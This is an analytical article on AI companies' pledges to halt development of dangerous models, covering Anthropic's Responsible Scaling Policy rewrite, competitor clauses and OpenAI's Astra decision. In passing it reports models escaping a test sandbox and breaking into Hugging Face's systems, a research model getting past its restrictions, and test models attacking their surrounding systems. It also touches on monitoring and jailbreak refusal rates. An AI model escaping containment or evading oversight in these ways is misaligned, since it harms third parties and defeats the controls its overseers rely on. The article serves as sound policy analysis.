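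Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the seven experts, went further, saying in a comment on the Future of Life Institute's summary page that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The frameworks don't go that far. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both still make release conditional on reducing the risk, though they keep discretion over what counts as enough.

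Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, including all four it accused of retreating. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* includes a reply from only one company, Mistral, which was not one of the four. Mistral argued that the index penalises companies that publish their weights, and that outside scrutiny of open models is a check on a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe. It did not address pausing. Axios noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risks and that several of its experts share those concerns. This is a good reason to treat the grades with some caution, but it matters less for claims about wording, which anyone can check by comparing two versions of a framework.

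Comparing versions does not reveal why a company made a change. SaferAI's researchers argue that without change logs and reasons, outsiders cannot easily distinguish a legitimate adaptation from a weaker commitment. The signatories had promised in Seoul to publish their reasons for each update. Google DeepMind includes a list of past changes in its framework, and *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presented version 3.0 as expanding the risks it covered and refining how the company assessed them. That description would fit either a stricter or a looser halting clause, because a company can refine an assessment in either direction.

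## Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause alone?

Anthropic gave its reasons on 24 February 2026, the day its new policy took effect. Until then, it had promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, whatever other developers did. It now promises to delay in only two situations, and both depend on its competitors.

### The promise up to version 2.2

Anthropic built its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as writing that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures could not keep up.

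In version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, Anthropic called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The same sentence appears in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to show that a model was well short of each capability threshold. If it couldn't, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold, even without proof of danger. The model then needed the ASL-3 safeguards, which were a deployment standard against misuse and a security standard against theft of the weights by criminals, terrorists and most other attackers.

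If those safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use quicker measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from use or, where security was the problem, delete the weights. It would also "pause training" of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place and sufficient.

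This pause was narrower than it sounds. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that meeting the security standard alone was enough to continue training. If the safeguards against misuse had failed, Anthropic would therefore have had to withhold a release but could have continued training. It also expected to need its strictest measures only rarely.

Outsiders understood the promise more simply. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, said in the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* that if Anthropic believed its tools had outstripped its ability to control them, "they would stop building them."

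### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

The difference is small for known biological and chemical weapons, where Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It is much larger for more dangerous capabilities. Under version 2.2, Anthropic expected that a model able to substantially help a state weapons programme would need ASL-4 safeguards, the next level up. Under version 3.0, for models that help create new weapons, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses.

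The change is similar for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Version 2.2 required at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop states from stealing models. Anthropic now promises to fund "moonshot" security research, keep records of all critical development work, and test its models' behaviour systematically. These projects are useful, but a company could complete them and still be unable to stop such a theft.

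Anthropic replaced the old requirements with two kinds of document. The first is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, safeguards, policy, and alignment (making models behave as intended). Anthropic says these goals are "not hard commitments" and promises to grade its own progress. It says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it failed to reach it.

The second is a Risk Report, due every three to six months, in which Anthropic estimates the risk left after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether to go ahead. If they rely heavily on marginal risk, arguing that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

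### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which it defines by its threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help make a new biological weapon but fell short of that threshold would not trigger them.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
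| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay until its own overall risk reduction is at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make "a significant effort" to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

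The last row is the case that worries Anthropic, but the policy's list of commitments leaves it out. Version 3.0 also reverses the effect of uncertainty. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a model as dangerous if it could not tell whether it was, but now it has no duty to delay if it cannot tell what its competitors are doing. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies and will have to use its judgement.

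Readers noticed the gap, and in version 3.1, on 2 April, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this was appropriate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the table does not cover. This is a statement of intent, and Anthropic described the addition as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy.

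The other updates up to July concerned thresholds and oversight. Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees; previously, it went to all staff with regular clearance. None of these updates restored the earlier promise to pause.

### Anthropic's argument

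Anthropic argues that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does, while its old policy limited the risk from its own models whether or not anyone else did the same. In its view, if it paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

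In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic gave three further reasons for thinking the old approach would fail. The first was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave unclear results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic could be cautious with its own models on this evidence, but could not use the evidence to persuade other companies or governments to act.

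The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in as the dangers became clearer, but they had moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. The third was that one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, on protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers. RAND considered that level of security "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies.

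Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so they were easy to meet. It says it rejected this because easy definitions would have undermined the spirit of the policy, and that it chose to rewrite the policy before its models reached those levels. Rewriting the policy was more honest than keeping the old labels on weaker safeguards.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the claim that stopping may not lower total risk. Suppose other companies' models carry a 6% chance of catastrophe and Anthropic's add one percentage point, for a total of 7%. If Anthropic stops, its one point disappears, but the risk from the others may rise as customers and researchers move to less careful companies. The total falls to 6.4% if that risk rises by 0.4 points, but rises to 7.5% if it rises by 1.5 points.

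The argument depends on how competitors would respond to a pause, and Anthropic doesn't estimate this in either the policy or the announcement. Competitors might slow down too if they felt less pressure to keep up. A leading company that gave up revenue because its model was too dangerous would also send governments a stronger warning than any report. Anthropic's argument is most convincing for a company that is behind, since others already offer whatever its model can do, and weaker for a company with a narrow lead, whose model may add a new danger.

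### The objections

Much of the criticism was about trust. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He also pointed out that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the change, had not been at Anthropic when it made those commitments.

Karnofsky, whose 2024 primer had made the case for if-then promises, defended the rewrite in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast." But he argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have got a different impression.

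A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that Anthropic's own staff had given this impression. The commenter wrote that employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company, and that almost all of them had called it an explicit commitment. The commenter made an exception for Karnofsky, saying his remarks had been consistent. This is one person's account of private conversations, but it explains why pointing to the small print did not satisfy everyone.

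The policy's text supports Karnofsky only in part. Version 2.2 did let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. But Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that this situation had not yet arisen. It instead changed the policy through its general power of amendment, which requires the board's approval.

Another objection comes from Anthropic's own review of what had worked, in which it says the old policy pushed it to develop better safeguards. Anthropic had hoped for this because it expected staff to treat the safeguards as requirements for launching and training models. If that is why the policy worked, replacing requirements with goals should make it work less well. Anthropic replies that ambitious public goals can create similar pressure. By 2 April it had met two of its goals, launching the security research projects and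 completing an internal report, but neither shows what happens when a goal would delay an important model.

The Centre for the Governance of AI was more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which concludes that being honest about constraints is better, on balance, than keeping commitments "that won't be followed in practice." It adds that whether the change does any good will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

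That is a reasonable defence of the rewrite, but it casts doubt on the Seoul pledge. If Anthropic, which had the highest-rated framework, would not have kept a promise to pause alone, there is little reason to expect other companies to keep theirs.

The two policies would differ most in practice for a model that dramatically speeds up AI research. Version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to show that it could protect such a model from theft by states, or to hold the model back. Under the new policy, whether Anthropic must delay the model depends first on its competitors.

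### Is the change compatible with the halt pledge?

Anthropic's best defence is the sentence in the Commitments that lets companies' "approaches" evolve if they publish their reasons. Anthropic clearly disclosed its 2026 rewrite and published its reasons. It had been less clear about an earlier change. It had promised to define ASL-4, including the tests that would warn of it, before training ASL-3 models. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, the company's main version history did not explicitly mention that it had dropped this promise, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page did.

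The opposing, narrow reading is that a company may change its methods but not drop the pledge itself. The wording also supports this reading, since the halt pledge is the only sentence in the numbered paragraphs of AGORA's copy in which the companies "commit" to do or not do something. But the introduction counts all eight paragraphs as "approaches," so the wording can't settle the matter.

Anthropic's reasons are a better way to judge the change, because the Commitments justify changes by "the evolving state of the science." The ambiguity of its tests is a scientific reason and would justify new tests or thresholds, but it is a weaker reason for dropping the pause, since the old policy already handled ambiguity by assuming the worst. The political climate and competitors' behaviour are not scientific reasons.

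The strictest safeguards are hard to build partly for scientific reasons, but that difficulty weakens Anthropic's case for dropping its promise. The halt pledge applies when a company cannot build the safeguards it needs, so Anthropic is citing the situation that should trigger a pause as a reason to drop the promise.

A more ingenious defence is that the Commitments let companies define thresholds using "other relevant risk factors," which could include what competitors have already released. Anthropic could have promised to halt if its models added more than a set amount of risk to the existing danger. But it kept thresholds based on what its models can do, and it promises to acknowledge when they pose significant risks "in absolute terms," even if they add little to the total.

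The view that the halt pledge must survive a rewrite is therefore more convincing. On that view, Anthropic's framework stopped meeting paragraph IV's residual-risk rule in February 2026, because its new procedure lets the company continue if the benefits justify the risk. But the halt pledge itself is about conduct, so Anthropic breaks it only by developing or deploying a model whose risk it cannot bring below a threshold, not by announcing that it might.

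Anthropic has continued to link its policy to the Commitments. It wrote in version 2.2 that the policy "helps satisfy" them, but that sentence is not in version 3.4. In July 2026, however, Anthropic still listed the Commitments on its Transparency Hub, a web page about its safety practices, among those it was "meeting and working towards." They appear below an entry on the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework, a second document that Anthropic wrote to comply with California's law and other regulations. Anthropic may regard the two documents together as its response to the Commitments. The entry mentions the February rewrite but does not explain how it fits with the pledge to halt.

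The UK government's official page for the Commitments offers no guidance either. In June 2026, it still listed its last update as 7 February 2025, a year before Anthropic's rewrite.

If Anthropic ever goes ahead with a model it considers too dangerous in absolute terms, its own rules should make this fairly easy to notice. When it relies on marginal risk because industry-wide risk is high, it must explain in the Risk Report how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. It may redact parts of the published report, but since July it has had to say when it has done so.

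## Does the pledge bind the companies together or each one separately?

Each company made the halt pledge for itself, although the plural wording, "organisations commit", might suggest a joint undertaking. Each company chooses its own thresholds, judges whether its model has reached them, and decides whether its safeguards are enough. Freshfields introduces this part of the text with the words "Each company also agreed", and Tech Monitor reported in 2024 that the signatories had not agreed on a common definition of the thresholds.

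### Twenty separate promises

The Commitments, in AGORA's copy, lack what a joint agreement to halt would need. They set no threshold that means the same thing for every company, place no duty on the others when one company stops, and give them no way to learn that it has stopped.

Without a shared threshold, the pledge could require one company to halt but not another, even if both had the same model. If a model could cause 500 deaths and no safeguard worked, a company using xAI's lower figure for severe harm would have reason to stop, while one using OpenAI's might continue, and neither would have broken the pledge.

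If one signatory halts, the other nineteen may continue with equally capable models as long as their own assessments allow it. The closest the commitments come to a duty towards other signatories is in paragraph V, where the companies promise to "contribute to and take into account emerging best practice, international standards, and science". A competitor's halt would be useful evidence about risk, so a company ought to consider it, but it could still go ahead.

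The companies also have no clear duty to warn each other. One general practice they affirm is "to work toward information sharing", but the text doesn't specify with whom or about what. Paragraph VII sets no deadline for public reports, and it lets a company limit sensitive details to trusted actors such as its home government. Because the signatories have six home governments between them, a company in California could find its new model too dangerous to continue with and tell the US government, while a company in Beijing would have to discover the same danger itself.

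One advantage of separate promises is that one company's breach doesn't free the others. In an ordinary bargain, each side performs because the other does, so a serious breach by one may free the other, but the companies in Seoul promised nothing to each other. Taken literally, the pledge requires a company to halt when its frontier model exceeds the threshold the company set, even if a competitor has just released a more dangerous model.

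### The thresholds that governments planned to set

The next day, governments tried to supply the missing common standard. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, as published by the Australian government, the 27 countries and the European Union planned to work with companies, civil society and academia "to identify thresholds" for severe risk, with "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. The UK government said more firmly in its press release that countries had agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds".

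The ministers were already concerned about models that could meaningfully help non-state groups develop, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. They were also concerned about models able or inclined to escape human oversight by getting around their safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting themselves without permission. They wanted to judge such risks by a model's safeguards, reach and likely uses as well as its capabilities.

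An international agreement based on the ministers' statement could have applied to the companies through Paragraph II of the Commitments, which says their thresholds "should align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". Five of the signatories' six home governments backed the statement, all except China's. An agreement among those five would have covered seventeen of the twenty companies, though the word "should" leaves companies some room to refuse.

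Even then, the governments' thresholds would have served a different purpose from the companies' own. Michelle Donelan said companies would decide when to hold back a model, while countries would set thresholds "where risks become severe". The ministers defined severity by the risk a model would pose without appropriate mitigations. Such a threshold shows when a company needs safeguards, but not how much risk may remain once it has them. The ministers also attached no promise to stop.

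Neither the Paris summit in February 2025 nor the New Delhi summit a year later produced common thresholds. The difficulty was partly technical, as the OECD's experts had found when they tried to translate between risk and capability.

In September 2026, a joint statement started by the Norwegian prime minister and the Finnish president still called on governments to develop common standards, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. The leaders of Australia, Canada and Singapore signed the statement, and ministers from all three countries had backed the plan for shared thresholds in Seoul.

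### What the competitor clauses allow

Without a shared standard, several companies added competitor clauses to their own frameworks. These clauses let a company relax its safeguards or thresholds because of what other developers have done. SaferAI's study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warns that measuring risk relative to competitors "could enable collective weakening of standards over time".

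Anthropic put its clause in a footnote to version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 14 May 2025. It applied if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own models, and invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

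OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 15 April 2025 has a fuller version, under the heading "Marginal risk". If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, it could adjust the level of safeguards it requires in that capability area. It must first judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim.

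OpenAI's conditions are stricter than Anthropic's were. OpenAI has to wait for the other company to act and then keep stronger safeguards than that company, while Anthropic could have acted on a forecast and promised no minimum standard. Fortune (2025) reported that critics still objected to the clause when OpenAI introduced it.

Under a less-discussed passage in OpenAI's framework, the internal Safety Advisory Group considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors, when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient for a release. These deployments are other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The passage does not require OpenAI to announce anything or to stay ahead of the other company. A competitor's weak safeguards could therefore influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI invoking the formal clause.

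Under version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind can judge a model's security adequate if it matches that of similar models. If the whole industry guards its model weights badly, each company's security looks adequate by that standard.

Meta built the comparison with other companies' models into the threshold in its 2025 framework. A model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a competitor's model already gave the same help, Meta's model did not reach that level, and Meta did not have to lower a safeguard, announce an exception or confirm anything about the competitor.

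OpenAI and Anthropic protected their thresholds against this sort of drift by fixing what they compared a model with. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools of 2021. In version 2.2, Anthropic compared what an attacker could do with its model and with online resources from 2023, to "measure risk relative to the world in 2023". With a fixed comparison, a model that is dangerous today will still count as dangerous after competitors have matched it, so outsiders can see when the company chooses to respond less strictly. Under Meta's wording, the same model would no longer count as dangerous.

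The competitor clauses also change the kind of promise the companies are making. In a mutual agreement, one party's breach can excuse the others, but all the parties have obligations to each other. A competitor clause gives a signatory that excuse without any obligation to the other signatories. This is hard to reconcile with the Commitments, which refer to risks "posed by a model or system", not the risk it adds to what others have already released. The defence that competitors are among the "other relevant risk factors" is strongest for Meta, whose threshold mentioned uniqueness from the start, and weaker for a company that sets a fixed threshold and later lowers the safeguards.

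### Two companies and one threshold

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, are both in the position of the invented company from the earlier example. Each has a similar model with a residual risk of 1.5% a year, above its threshold of 1%, and neither can find a better safeguard. (These figures are also invented.) Under the halt pledge, each company must stop. If both do, neither model adds any risk.

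Then Alder releases its model anyway. Most people who might misuse Birch's model can now get the same help from Alder's. Birch's model would make a difference to only a few, perhaps because it is better at one step of the work or answers some questions that Alder's refuses. Birch's analysts estimate that releasing their model would raise the total risk from 1.5% to 1.8%. If Birch compares only this increase of 0.3 percentage points with its 1% threshold, its model passes.

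Other companies with similar models can repeat the calculation.

| Models on the market | Total risk per year | Added by the newest model | Is the addition below 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1.5% | 1.5 points | No |
| Alder and Birch | 1.8% | 0.3 points | Yes |
| Alder, Birch and a third company | 2.0% | 0.2 points | Yes |
| Alder, Birch and two more companies | 2.1% | 0.1 points | Yes |

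Only Alder fails the marginal test, because it released its model when there was nothing else to compare it with. The models are equally dangerous and differ only in their order of release. By the end, the total risk is more than double what any of the four companies said it would tolerate.

Alder's breach ends once Birch's model is on the market, because withdrawing Alder's model would then reduce the total only from 1.8% to 1.5%. Alder can say that its model adds just 0.3 percentage points, and that it too passes. Together the two companies accept responsibility for 0.6 points. The other 1.2 points come from attacks that either model could have made possible, and under a marginal test neither company has to count them.

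Alder does not have to be a signatory either. A developer that never made the pledge, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, could release a similar model first without breaking any promise, and all signatories with a marginal test could then release theirs.

The real clauses would treat Birch differently. Meta's 2025 wording would probably have let Birch release its model, since that model no longer uniquely enables the attack. OpenAI's conditions are harder to meet. Birch would have to argue that raising the total risk by a fifth, from 1.5% to 1.8%, is not a "meaningful" increase, and keep better safeguards than Alder. Alder's safeguards remove 70% of the risk, so Birch could meet the second condition by removing 71%, although its own threshold requires more than 80%. A third company could then also compare itself with Alder, so it wouldn't have to match Birch's safeguards.

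Under Anthropic's old footnote, the first release might not have been a breach. If Alder and Birch each believed that the other was about to cross the threshold with weak safeguards, each could have lowered its own requirements before either had released anything. Both might have been wrong, since neither had a duty to tell the other its plans.

Anthropic's current policy has a different gap. Suppose Alder and Birch both adopt its promises to delay, and both have models that are highly capable in Anthropic's sense. Neither is in the lead, and neither can argue that its risk is contained, so neither has to delay. The promises would constrain Birch only after Alder had made its own model safe. Anthropic hopes that such commitments will help to avoid "an inadvertent 'race to the bottom'". They could do so once one company had made its model safe, but they give neither company a reason to go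 first.

### The case for comparing with competitors

The companies defend marginal tests by arguing that a decision should be judged by what it changes. After Alder's release, Birch can only choose between a risk of 1.5% and one of 1.8%, and if it halts, it may lose customers, researchers and the money that pays for its safety work. OpenAI makes a version of this point when it writes that another developer's release could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". A rule that ignored this might force the more careful company out of the market for very little benefit.

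This is a sound way to measure the effect of one release when everyone else's behaviour is fixed, but a poor rule for companies that are watching each other. If Alder knows that Birch will follow, its own release does more harm than the 1.5 points counted against it, because it also prompts the later releases. And if Birch knows that it is allowed to follow, it has less reason to spend money on a safeguard that would get its model below 1% in absolute terms.

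The marginal figure is also harder to estimate than the original one. To calculate the 0.3 points, Birch has to know how often Alder's safeguards fail and how much the two groups of potential attackers overlap. Alder doesn't have to share that information. OpenAI sensibly limits itself to "public evidence of the safeguards applied" when it considers other companies' models, but a competitor may have unpublicised safeguards. Birch would then underestimate Alder's safeguards and conclude too easily that its own model adds little.

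A company could consider the effect of competitors without using it as an excuse. Birch could publish both numbers, 1.5% and 0.3 points, and treat the first as binding. If it decided to release anyway, it could openly say that it was breaking the pledge and explain why. That would be embarrassing, but the public and other governments would at least learn that total risk had passed the level the companies called intolerable.

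### The proposals of 2026

By late 2026, the heads of some leading companies were asking for the kind of joint arrangement that the Commitments lack. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on AI companies to slow down. According to CNA, he described building the technology too fast as "reckless", and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him.

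Amodei proposed giving independent evaluators the same sort of access as employees, so that they could check whether a company was following its safety practices and report incidents. He also wanted companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and countries to cooperate. A company can let in evaluators by itself, as Anthropic promised to do, but the other steps need partners. Evaluators would still help with the problem facing Alder and Birch, because each company could learn from an independent source whether the other's safeguards worked. In Seoul, the companies had promised only to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all".

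The world leaders' statement of September 2026 goes further on notice and verification. Its signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that would set standards for frontier AI, make it possible to verify them, and "convene states when capability thresholds were crossed", in CNA's words. Under such a system, governments would discuss Alder's discovery that its model had crossed a threshold, whereas under the Commitments that discussion starts inside Alder.

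Anthropic had already described part of a joint regime in its own policy. The company thinks third parties should govern all the relevant developers, deciding which of them must make a case that their systems are safe and whether each case is good enough. It adds that each company's security would have to stop the most capable attackers outside the regime, but members "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". The strictest security is among the hardest safeguards to build, so an agreement that reduced the number of likely thieves would make it easier for every member to stay below its threshold.

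OpenAI made a more specific proposal around the beginning of December. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities, which developers could adjust as safety techniques improve. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that common standards are meant to keep developers who put safety first from losing out to those who don't. The proposal is close to what the ministers had hoped to work out before Paris, but it adds the requirement that companies demonstrate their safeguards before continuing.

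OpenAI favours using perplexity, combined with other tests, to locate the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that always gave the correct next word a one in ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower figure. Because perplexity measures general ability and not safeguards, OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

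A shared threshold based on perplexity would make it much harder for each company to define the limit in its own favour. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are difficult to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains from letting a model reason in steps, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI has published its own figures, but outsiders can't verify them because the company calculated them with internal code. For now, a shared threshold would still depend on each company's own measurement.

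Under a common standard, Birch would have to show that its own safeguards were sufficient and could no longer pass by pointing to Alder. The agreement would still have to deal with Alder going ahead anyway, or with a company that never joined. OpenAI leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. Amodei had proposed legislation on the pace of development a few hours earlier, and a legislature would at least have the power to compel a company that refuses.

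CNA reports that some critics distrust the idea and suspect the leading companies of wanting to limit competition or cut spending before going public. The suspicion about competition is hard to dismiss, since an agreement among the largest producers to slow releases would benefit them even if the danger were imaginary. Outside verification would help with this too, because a company that had to show evaluators why a model was unsafe would find it harder to use safety as a pretext.

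To illustrate the need for common standards, Altman and Brockman cited OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to pause the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. They wrote that the pause put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, and that OpenAI did not know whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards.

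## Did OpenAI halt when a model reached its highest threshold?

OpenAI did not fully halt. In August 2026 it found that a model called Astra might have reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It stopped some of the work on Astra, continued the rest under stricter controls, and began to release the model less than four weeks later. It stopped much more work in late September, but that was because a research model had got past its restrictions.

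Astra is still the closest test of the halt pledge. OpenAI had published the threshold more than a year earlier, announced when it thought a model might have reached it, and described what it did next.

### What OpenAI had promised to do at Critical

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was still in force that August. It required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified a Critical standard for safeguards. It also required OpenAI to have adequate safeguards during development and before release.

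OpenAI hadn't published a standard for Critical models in its Preparedness Framework. The examples of safeguards in the appendix and the list of security practices are for models at the High level, one step down. OpenAI wrote that it expected "to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level with any model". But by the time it rated Astra Critical, it had announced a rewrite and not replaced the old version. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the old version dates back to 2023.

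Read literally, the framework therefore required a halt as soon as a model reached Critical, unless OpenAI had already written a standard internally.

### The stops of August 2026

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from several days of internal tests and experts' views that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI was introducing stricter security, including isolated test environments, limits on network access, better protection for the model's weights, and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet these requirements.

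Work that met the new security requirements could continue. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI would "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. The framework, however, uses the word "halt". OpenAI's milder reading is defensible if the new requirements were the missing Critical standard, because the duty to halt would then have ended almost as soon as it began. But OpenAI did not describe them that way, and it was still putting them in place.

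OpenAI was already dealing with a breach from July, when some of its models escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Astra was not involved.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) revealed how much work had stopped:

- Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research tasks that could execute code or reach the internet. It then decided task by task what could resume.
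- It paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well.
- Its largest planned RL run was still on hold.
- A "significant number" of Astra training and evaluation tasks were also still on hold, eleven days after OpenAI had announced the new requirements, because it had not yet moved them to secure enough environments.

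Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) made clear.

OpenAI has given slightly different reasons for the two-week pause. On 18 August it cited both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, linked the pause only to the incident, although the pause had covered some of Astra's training. The hold on the largest run had more to do with the threshold. OpenAI said it had held back larger runs "for future versions of Astra" while it set higher standards for their training environments. Its framework requires extra safeguards for any model it forecasts will reach Critical, and successors to a model that may already have reached that level are obvious candidates. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place, but still held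 back some smaller experiments.

OpenAI reported that these stops caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. It also expects staff to pause an activity if the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule is much clearer than the halt pledge because it has a deadline and staff are expected to stop when they are unsure.

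The number of tasks that failed the new requirements suggests that OpenAI was poorly prepared. It had promised to start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision, and it had been treating new models as High in cybersecurity since February. In its defence, the results that changed its mind about Astra had arrived within a few days.

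### The decision to release Astra

By 1 September OpenAI had dropped the phrase "cannot rule out" and stated that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra did far better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led tests, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and worked out how to exploit them.

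In the same post, OpenAI said it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". The public therefore learned at the same time that the model was definitely Critical and that OpenAI considered it safe enough to release. If OpenAI was right about the safeguards, the halt pledge did not apply, because mitigations could keep the risk low enough.

OpenAI wanted safeguards against two dangers, and it published some test results for each.

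| Danger | Main safeguards | Evidence from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People use Astra for serious cyberattacks | Training to refuse, automatic screening of requests, stricter limits for risky accounts, advanced functions only for selected testers | Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get round its refusals, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Astra takes harmful actions without permission | Training to respect restrictions, monitoring of its reasoning and actions, automatic stops | Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol did so 56% of the time |

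These are large improvements, but they don't establish how much risk remains. Astra still complied with 8.5% of the requests, so the screening and monitoring have to catch those. OpenAI did not report in the post how many would get past all the safeguards together.

The strength of the evidence from the perfect result in the other test also depends on how many times OpenAI ran it, which the post does not mention. If OpenAI ran the test 100 times, a model that misbehaved 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect result (0.97¹⁰⁰). A 3% rate would be far better than 56%, but it could matter a great deal for a model that does millions of tasks.

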